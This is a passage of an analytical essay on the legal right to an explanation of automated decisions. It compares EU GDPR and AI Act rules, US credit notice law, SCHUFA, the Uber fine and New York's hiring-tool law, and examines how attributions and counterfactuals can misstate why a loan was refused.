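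The draft is not binding. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). In a notice for a workshop that month, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the AP promised to publish the guidance later in the year. No final version appears to have been published by December 2026. Even a final text would be one authority's reading of the GDPR, and a court could reject that reading, though the draft follows C-203/22 fairly closely on these points.

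### Fourteen pages of documentation

The bank could also go to the other extreme and attach fourteen pages of model documentation. These pages disclose the complete formula, the applicant's data under coded variable names, accuracy statistics and a chart of feature attributions. The missed payments appear on page nine as "DLQ_24M = 2". To notice that the value should be 1, the applicant would have to know that it counts late payments in the past 24 months.

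This letter fails in the EU under C-203/22 because it is unintelligible. The AP's draft contains a smaller example of the same fault, a refusal that cites the applicant's high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". An American lender would also have trouble with this letter, because the annex doesn't identify the principal reasons.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether a good chart of feature attributions would satisfy the GDPR. Of about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions who were approached, nine completed a questionnaire. The researchers also held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts were asked to imagine being the in-house legal consultant of a bank whose software had refused a customer credit. The researchers had trained this software, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), on German credit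 data, and it was right about 81% of the time.

The study used four kinds of explanation, each with a short text about the method:

- a chart of how much each input matters across all customers, computed with SHAP, a widely used method for feature attribution
- SHAP charts for the individual customer
- a table of two counterfactuals from a program called DiCE
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one giving the rule that led to the refusal and the other a rule that would have led to approval

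Each expert assessed the general SHAP chart and two of the other three explanations. They did this for two customers whom the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

The general chart did worst. The experts thought that it lacked information about the customer's own case and that no customer could use it to argue that they were creditworthy. They disagreed about the individual SHAP charts. One expert called them "somewhat useful", another found them "too difficult for me", and several would have preferred plain text. The experts split evenly on whether these charts would let a customer contest the refusal, but most thought them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Opinions of LORE's rules varied the most, from useless to very clear, though only four people saw them. Across all four methods, most experts found the explanations hard to understand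 and thought they lacked information that the law requires.

Nine people are too few for percentages, and State and colleagues don't claim that their results are general. The experts were also lawyers imagining a customer, which doesn't test whether customers understand. But this bias probably strengthens the result, because if specialists in this part of the law can't work out what a chart means, a borrower with no training is unlikely to. More worryingly, the experts asked for the same information whether the customer had been refused rightly or wrongly. This is sensible, because the bank doesn't know at the time which refusals are mistakes, but it means that every letter has to be good enough for a customer who was wrongly refused, even though most readers won't have been.

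The annex is useless as a letter, but a lawyer or a consumer organisation could recompute the applicant's score from it, and the court's expert in Vienna wanted much the same material in C-203/22. The AP's solution is to present the explanation in layers, with a short overview first and the detail behind a link, where documentation like the annex can be quite valuable.

### True factors, no figures

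The fourth letter is the most common kind in the United States: "The principal reasons were delinquent credit obligations and excessive obligations in relation to income." It correctly lists what counted against the applicant and omits their employment, which didn't. An applicant who believes they have missed only one payment has some reason to check their records. They still don't know which payments the bank means, how far they were from approval or how much debt would have been acceptable.

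The phrases come from a checklist of about two dozen reasons in a sample form in Regulation B, which also includes "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". Scoring software typically attaches a code to each factor, and the lender prints the matching phrase. The official commentary says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". American law therefore accepts this letter. The letter is also more useful than it would be alone, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles an applicant to a free copy of the credit report that led to a refusal, where they would find the false entry.

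In 2023 the CFPB tried to make these notices more informative. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to tick a box on the sample form unless the wording beside it specifically and accurately described the actual reason. A lender whose model refused someone because of their profession could not, for instance, write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

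The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the Bureau's general grounds as being that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that goes beyond the statute, and that the Bureau should reissue lawful guidance only where that reduces the burden of compliance. These grounds are not a finding that the circulars misread the law. The statute and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, with no exception for complex models, and a refused applicant can sue under the statute without the Bureau's help. The day after the withdrawal, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, published a paper on the guidance's "continued vitality".

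In practice, lenders face a lower risk of enforcement than in 2023. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, notes that the Bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. The rule against score-only letters still stands because it is in the regulation itself. The view that lenders must give more detail than the sample form offers has lost its clearest official support, but a court could still interpret the word "specific" to require that detail.

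The letter's compliance is less certain in Europe. Naming payment history and card debt arguably gives the "main elements" of the decision, as Article 86 of the AI Act requires. The letter should fail under the GDPR, because naming two factors doesn't explain the procedure and principles that the bank actually applied. The AP's draft is not entirely consistent on this point. It suggests replacing the jargon about "FEAT_1_V.0.1" with a plain statement that the bank rejected the application and that the size of the requested loan had the most influence. This is much easier to read, but it includes neither the applicant's data nor how they led to the outcome, both of which the draft requires in a specific explanation. The example makes sense as the opening of a letter, but a bank that sent it as a complete answer would not meet the draft's own requirements.

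### Advice that would take seven years

The fifth letter gives a counterfactual: "We would have approved your loan if you had been in your current job for sixteen years." The model adds 3 points for each year in the job, so seven more years would add 21 points and raise the score to 601. The explanation is short, clear and correct, but it is useless to someone who needs €15,000 now, and it draws their attention away from the missed payments.

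This may be the hardest of the five letters to challenge in Europe. The Court of Justice suggested statements of this kind but did not say that the change had to be achievable. An applicant could argue that a bank that knows of three such changes and mentions only the least helpful one has not really explained how the data affected the result. That argument is reasonable, but no ruling yet supports it. The AP's draft does caution that techniques of this kind may need additional information. In the United States, the letter would fail because length of employment raised this applicant's score and so can't be a principal reason for refusing them.

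A bank could send this letter without any bad intention. The program DiCE, for example, searches for the smallest change to a person's data that reverses the decision. Somebody has to decide how to measure seven years, €4,000 and one missed payment on the same scale, and the data don't show which of these changes a person could manage.

The legal experts in the study by State and colleagues had mixed views on counterfactuals. A small majority thought DiCE's table would help a customer contest the decision, partly because it showed the customer's own data, which the customer could check. One expert thought such an explanation "great to make a customer happy" but no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. Another thought a counterfactual was not much of an explanation if nobody could act on it.

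But unachievable counterfactuals are sometimes the most valuable. PPC Land describes a case from the AP's draft in which a Finnish man asked why a lender had automatically refused him. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could hardly use this to improve his next application, but it revealed that the lender was treating people differently by sex and language. Counterfactuals should therefore not all have to be achievable. The applicant with nine years in the job needs an achievable one because their problems, a false entry and a lot of debt, are ordinary.

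### A letter that would help

The bank has everything it needs for a sixth letter:

> We have refused your application for €15,000. A computer program scored it, and no employee took part in the decision. You scored 580, and we lend to people who score 600 or more. You missed two payments, on your phone bill in March 2025 and your credit card in January 2026, which lowered your score. With only one missed payment, you would have scored 610 and got the loan. Your card debt of €10,000 also lowered your score. With €6,000, you would have scored 600 and got the loan. Your nine years in your current job counted in your favour. We used no other information. The payment and debt records came from the credit agency named below. If anything here is wrong, you can reply to this email, and we will check it and score your application again. If it is correct but you think the decision is unfair, you can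 tell us why, and an employee who can overturn it will look at your case. You can also complain to the data protection authority. The full calculation is at the link below.

The letter helps mainly because it gives the dates and the names of the bills. "Two missed payments" might not surprise someone vaguely aware of having paid late, but an applicant who knows that they paid the phone bill in March will see the mistake at once. They also learn that correcting it would be enough to change the decision. The letter doesn't justify deducting 30 points for a missed payment, and like any single letter it is little use for exposing discrimination.

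The longer letter is still under 200 words, though it is more than ten times as long as the one about the minimum score. The bank's system can fill in the figures once somebody has written a plain phrase for each factor and linked each input to its source. The staff time depends mainly on how many people reply. As an invented example, if the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 5% of them reply and each reply takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 250 hours, or between six and seven weeks of one employee's time. A bank with poor data would get more replies. The AP also expects some saving, since people who understand which factors count are less likely to lodge hopeless objections.

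The bank's formula is unusually easy to explain because it has only three inputs, and each always moves the score in the same direction and by the same amount per unit. If a model's inputs interact, the bank would have to check each counterfactual by running the altered application through the model, and the result might hold only while everything else stayed the same. The AP calls some models opaque, such as large neural networks. It knows of no technique that explains them well enough, and it expects organisations to find out before they deploy a model whether they can explain its decisions. To send the sixth letter, a bank with an opaque model might have to use a different and perhaps less accurate one.

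The letter also has the drawback of disclosing much of the formula. It doesn't print the formula, but anyone can work out from it that a missed payment lowers the score by 30 points and €1,000 of debt lowers it by 5. The only unknowns left are the points for each year in a job and the constant from which the calculation starts. A competitor could calculate both from the letters of two applicants who had spent different lengths of time in their jobs. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs would be harder to reconstruct, so the simplest models are the easiest both to explain and to copy. A bank that wants to protect its formula as a trade secret would have to use the procedure from C-203/22.

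### Gaming and overload

Banks also object that people who know the rules will game them. Our applicant could borrow €4,000 from a relative, pay off part of the card debt and reapply with a score of 600. They would owe as much as before, but the credit agency would not see the new loan. This would be a problem for the bank. If the applicant repaid the €4,000 from savings or income instead, the objection would not apply, because the bank would have a safer customer.

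The objection could reasonably justify withholding only the exact amount of debt that the bank would have accepted. Nobody can game a list of past payments, and telling applicants what is on file about them doesn't help them to fake it. Similarly, the AP's draft lets an organisation shorten an explanation, but not omit it, if the risk of manipulation is concrete and demonstrable. The organisation must also tell the person that it has limited the explanation, why it did so, and that they can complain to the AP or go to court.

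The worry about overloading readers is better founded, as the fourteen-page annex shows. One expert in the study by State and colleagues wanted an explanation to contain as much information as possible, but admitted that this might make it harder to interpret. The consumer organisation BEUC wants the EU's guidelines on Article 86 to say that an explanation must let consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, including poor data, inadequate validation and ineffective human oversight. It fears that the right could otherwise become a "purely formal obligation". But a letter with enough evidence on all these points would look very much like the annex, and few applicants could judge a validation report. A market surveillance authority is much better placed to ask for one, and BEUC wants people to be able to take their complaint to such an authority as a second step.

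BEUC's other demands would add almost nothing to the length of a letter. It wants deployers to send explanations without waiting for a request and, if they believe they owe no explanation, to say why within a short deadline. The case for sending explanations without a request is strong, because people who don't know they have a right to one are unlikely to ask. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

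## How can a decision be kept outside the duty?

The bank whose letters appear in the previous section accepted that it owed an explanation, but a bank can also reply that it owes none. Most explanation duties apply only when software played a large enough part in a decision, and the organisation is usually the first to judge how large that part was. It may say that an employee made the decision, that the software only assisted, or that another company worked out the score. The refused applicant then has no explanation to check, and rarely knows enough about the process to dispute this.

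### An employee who confirms every refusal

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The same word limits the right to an explanation, because Article 15 guarantees information about a decision's logic only if Article 22 covers the decision. Suppose the bank in the loan example shows an employee the score of 580 and the recommendation "refuse", and the employee clicks "confirm". If the click makes this a human decision, the applicant loses both the right to contest it under Article 22 and the guarantee of an explanation.

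The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), draft guidance issued by the Dutch authority, the AP, in March 2025 also requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted.

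Courts have found it harder to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam held that the article did not apply to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, because Uber's staff had taken part. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic. Placing the burden of proof on Uber matters a great deal, since drivers cannot see what happens in a review team.

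Even with the bank's records, nominal review can be hard to recognise. An employee who handles 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is barely enough to open the file. A reviewer who never overturns a refusal may not be checking, but the model may also have been right every time. The bank could test its reviewers by adding files with known errors, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, and counting how many they catch. No rule described so far requires this.

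### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, according to the regulator's summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP found that Uber had breached the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine is among the largest under the GDPR, according to Vimal's *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m*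 (2026).

The case took a long time. In 2020, a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers, so the case did not depend on any one of them. The Dutch regulator then took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

Although the fine is large, it does little to settle whether nominal human review keeps a decision outside the duty. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention", so the AP did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. A platform that wants to avoid a similar fine could hire reviewers who investigate each case, or reviewers who only click to approve the automated result. PPC Land notes that the published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches,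 so it is also unclear how much of it was for keeping people uninformed.

The law may become more permissive before the appeal ends. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. According to PPC Land, these changes would have altered the analysis of Uber's conduct. This is plausible for the prohibition, but the proposal would help Uber much less with the finding that it did not inform its drivers.

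### SCHUFA and the divided decision

When one company computes a score and another acts on it, each can say the other is responsible for explaining the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a person, called OQ in the judgment, after a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

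The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to take the matter further. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether computing a score could itself be an Article 22 decision. The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. The lender made the decision but couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had computed it. SCHUFA knew, but said it had not made any decision.

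The Court of Justice closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that computing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads to the refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case, so the score itself affected OQ significantly. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22 and leave people without protection.

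The judgment puts the duty on the company that can explain the decision, so the Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract could pursue the credit agency. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

But "strongly" is also a threshold, and whether it is met depends on how the lender uses the score. Suppose twenty lenders buy the same score. Twelve refuse everyone below 600, while eight read the applicant's bank statements and treat the score as one fact among several. The agency calculates the score the same way for all twenty, yet it makes an Article 22 decision only about applicants to the first twelve. An applicant may not know which kind of lender they approached, and the agency may not know either.

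The judgment also leaves unclear whether it applies to lenders that build their own models. If an employee of such a lender draws strongly on the score but also considers the case, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score is already a decision. However, the Court was concerned with a score passed to a third party. If the ruling covers only such scores, an applicant would, oddly, have a weaker claim when one company both produces the score and decides on the loan than when two companies divide these tasks.

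### Software that merely assists

Other laws leave out the word "solely" and make the duty depend on how much the software contributed to the decision. On Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading, Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a human makes the decision, so having an employee click to approve it does not remove the duty.

Under the AI Act, a system can fall outside the duty at an earlier stage. Article 6(3) allows a provider to conclude that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people always remains high-risk, and scoring borrowers or ranking job applicants is normally profiling.

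The divided decision may be a bigger problem for Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation from the deployer that took the decision. An agency that sells scores uses the system but does not decide on the loan, while the bank decides but arguably uses only a number the system produced. On that reading, neither owes an explanation under Article 86. A court would probably resist this reading for the same reason as in SCHUFA, and the applicant could still seek an explanation from the agency under the GDPR.

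Colorado's new law has the widest trigger of the three because it covers software that only assists a decision, provided the output affects the outcome. A bank could say that it would have refused the applicant anyway, and someone would have to repeat the decision without the score to test this. The table compares the three rules once each applies.

| How the bank decides | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
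|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 600 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An employee confirms each refusal without looking | Covered, if the applicant or regulator can establish that the review is nominal | Covered | Covered |
| An employee weighs the bank's own score against other evidence | Probably not covered | Covered if the score substantially influences the result, though recital 171 is narrower | Covered if the score is more than trivial and affects the outcome |
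| The bank relies heavily on an agency's score | The agency is covered | Unclear who owes the explanation | Probably covered, through the bank |
| Software only checks that the form is complete | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Covering many decisions is of little use if the law requires little explanation of them. Colorado's law covers most of these decisions but requires only a plain-language description, while the GDPR covers fewer but, since C-203/22, sets a much higher standard for the explanation. An applicant whose file an employee really did consider may therefore get a short description in Denver and no explanation under Article 22 in Vienna.

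### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, provides the best evidence of what happens when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, so the law imposes a modest duty to explain in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

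The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and references at 30% is covered. If it merges the interview and references into one "personal assessment" worth 60%, it is no longer covered, although every candidate's total stays the same.

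For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study involving Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, 155 students searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as job seekers would, without applying, and spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice.

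These figures look like a compliance rate of about 5%, but nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance. If 300 did, it would be 6%. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether anything should have been there. It gives seven possible reasons for a missing document:

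- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends the notice by email or post.
- It has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these would be breaches. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

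The published audits looked suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below it. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. The city's penalty is at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

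The study has limits. Its sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The study took place only about four months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

### Two years of enforcement

A regulator with investigative powers should be able to find out what students could not. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). Few candidates know that a tool assessed them, and the city also made it hard to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's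 311 hotline never reached DCWP.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody has fully investigated these, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law.

Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies in the review had published audits. These companies had therefore already accepted that the law applied to them, or at least acted as if it did. The review could not have caught an employer that wrongly decided it was outside the law. In practice, an employer that published an audit was easier to investigate than one that published nothing.

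The sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints because the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that it may do so but rarely does. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It cited limited resources and said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument because the agency had barely looked for violations.

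The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the new approach reaches employers that have declared themselves exempt.

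### Why have narrow triggers at all?

Software plays some part in almost every office decision. A shop owner hiring a warehouse worker may search a folder of applications for the word "forklift" or sort the candidates by distance. If every use like this required a notice, applicants would receive one with every reply and soon stop reading them, including the few that mattered. A duty that covers only heavier reliance on software also gives employers a reason to rely on it less. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

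Part of the argument about small firms is that fixed compliance costs are higher per decision for them. In an invented example, a lender must spend €20,000 to write a plain phrase for each factor, trace the data to its sources and train staff. In the first year, that comes to €2 per refusal for a bank that refuses 10,000 people a year and €400 for a small lender that refuses 50. The small lender might give up the software and rely on a manager's hunch, which is not obviously fairer and which most of these rules do not require anyone to explain.

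Both are good reasons to exempt something, but neither justifies exempting a decision because of how an organisation describes its own process. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. This would exempt a spelling checker and end the argument about weights, and an outsider could check a system's function more easily than its influence on a manager. But it would also cover a shop owner who sorts candidates by distance, so it would still need an exception for trivial uses.

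For small firms, a lighter duty may work better than an exemption. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give an adverse action notice, whatever part software played in the decision. Regulation B lets a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year give these notices orally. This spares small lenders much of the paperwork while still entitling refused applicants to reasons.

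## Can a plausible explanation misstate how the decision was made?

A letter can give clear reasons for a refusal and still be wrong about what produced it. The applicant can't tell this from the wording, so they have to take the reasons on trust. This matters legally because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Sometimes the reasons come from an exact calculation that depends on a choice the letter doesn't mention, and an equally exact calculation based on a different choice would have produced a different reason. In other cases, the stated reasons don't match the actual basis for the decision at all, which is the main worry when a language model writes them.

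### How an attribution picks the main reason

The feature attribution in the loan example compared the applicant's score with the average applicant's and divided the difference among the inputs. A program can use any other reference profile instead of the average applicant.

Suppose a bank computes a score as 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) + 0.3 × years at the current address, and lends to anyone who scores at least 26. An applicant earns €40,000 and has lived at their address for two years. They score 20 + 0.6 = 20.6, so the bank refuses them.

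The average applicant earns €50,000, has six years at their address and scores 26.8. Income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5.0 points to the gap, and the address contributes 0.3 × (2 − 6) = −1.2. The bank could instead use a reference group that averages €44,000 and fifteen years at their address, such as the people it only just approved.

| Reference group | Its average score | Income | Years at address | Main reason |
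|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (50 and 6) | 26.8 | −5.0 | −1.2 | Income |
| Applicants only just approved (44 and 15) | 26.5 | −2.0 | −3.9 | Address |

As with the two American methods for identifying principal reasons, both calculations are exact, and the organisation chooses the reference group. "The main reason was your income" is therefore incomplete unless the letter also states whom the bank compared the applicant with. Most readers will assume that income mattered most in an absolute sense, which the arithmetic doesn't support.

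Even the direction of a factor's effect can change with the comparison group. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives an example using a formula that combines wages and savings. One customer's wages were the strongest factor in their favour when they were compared with the whole population, but the strongest factor against them when they were compared with people who had repaid their loans.

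The same thing happens in more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and fitted a model that adds up many small decision trees. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency was the leading reason for the refusal. When the comparison was with people who had passed despite payment histories closer to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the leading reason was the applicant's use of revolving credit. Everyone in both groups had passed, so even a rule to compare applicants with successful ones would not have determined which reason came first.

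### Inputs that work together

In a weighted sum, each input has a separate effect. When a model's inputs interact, many attribution programs use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The program starts from the reference profile and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes after each switch. It does this for every possible order, or estimates the result from a sample of orders, and averages the changes for each input. In a weighted sum the order makes no difference, so each input's Shapley value is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the reference value.

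*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a version of this procedure for letters refusing credit in the United States. The factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows how averaging a factor's effect over the different orders in which factors can be switched can hide the fact most worth checking. In its example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units by themselves, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the first two factors is switched first adds nothing, and the other then adds 4. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 2. A letter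 with room for two reasons therefore names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The alternative of ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes fails in other cases. Suppose a model imposes a penalty if either of two facts is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither fact seems to matter. The paper doesn't offer a rule that works for both cases, and there may not be one, because when two facts act jointly, how much of the result to attribute to each is partly a convention.

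### Several true counterfactuals

A counterfactual search tries altered versions of the applicant's data until it finds a small change that reverses the decision. The applicant who scored 20.6 needed 5.4 more points. They would have got the loan with €10,800 more income, eighteen more years at their address, or €6,000 more income and eight more years there. All three statements are true, and which one the search returns depends on how it weighs years against euros.

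A counterfactual that nobody can act on may still expose discrimination, as the refusal of the Finnish loan applicant showed. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that contesting a decision as discriminatory means testing the characteristics that the organisation should not have considered, such as ethnicity or sex.

These characteristics can also matter only in combination. A hiring model that rejects a woman from an ethnic minority might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Checking every combination of three yes-or-no characteristics takes seven tests, and checking every combination of ten takes 1,023. Huang and Grote regard this as a serious drawback. It seems a minor one for a scoring model, which can process a thousand altered applications quickly, but 1,023 results would not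 fit in a letter.

A true counterfactual can also depend on conditions that the applicant doesn't know about. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a decision tree, trained on German credit data, that refuses an applicant for having no savings. Savings above 100 Deutschmarks would reverse the decision, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Someone who opened one to put the savings in could be refused again. The paper proposes printing such conditions next to the counterfactual, which would take only a sentence or two.

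### Do the methods agree?

Researchers have known for years that attribution methods often give different answers. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) showed that even methods based on the Shapley value differ, because they make different assumptions about the inputs they treat as absent. Krishna and colleagues later compared six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. (A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the factors in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) *XALIGN* (2026) recounts that data scientists told Krishna and colleagues in interviews that they often saw such disagreement in their work.

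*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to two choices: what value replaces an input that the program treats as absent, and how the program counts joint effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the most commonly reported disagreements are not real, because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same reference profile and treat absent inputs in the same way, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these steps is a substantive disagreement.

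By that standard, the two rows of the income and address table are consistent. This is correct, but it doesn't help the applicant, whose letter gives one main reason without identifying which quantity the program computed.

An explanation can depend on the model as well as the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied one attribution method to different models and found that attributions can differ even when the models' predictions are the same. If a bank replaced its model with one that made the same decision in every case, it might therefore have to give customers different reasons, and each set of reasons could be accurate for its own model.

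A bank can't avoid these problems by picking the best method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that includes credit data, found that no method was best under all conditions, and warns that choosing by reputation can lead to explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate". Different measures of fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *XALIGN* suggests using disagreement between methods to gain insight into the model. That is good advice for a developer who can compare several charts, but an applicant gets one letter and never finds out that another method would have given a different reason.

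### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even an accurate explanation may be weak evidence against a decision. Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods can reveal errors in cases similar to the applicant's but can't establish an error in the applicant's own case.

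A decision can be judged by the organisation's own standard. A bank wants to lend to people whose true chance of repaying, given the facts about them, is above some threshold, so refusing an applicant above that threshold is wrong. But an explanation describes the model, not the applicant's true chance. To tell whether a refusal was wrong, the applicant has to add some intuition about how lending should work, such as that very similar people should get the same decision.

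One of their counterexamples, slightly adapted, shows why this isn't enough. A bank knows a single number about each applicant, which happens to equal their true chance of repaying. It wants to lend to applicants above 0.5, but its model instead approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant with 0.20 is refused and learns that 0.26 would have been enough. They object that the two cases are almost the same and deserve the same answer. They are right, and their objection reveals a real error in the model, but the error is the approval at 0.26, and the refusal at 0.20 was correct.

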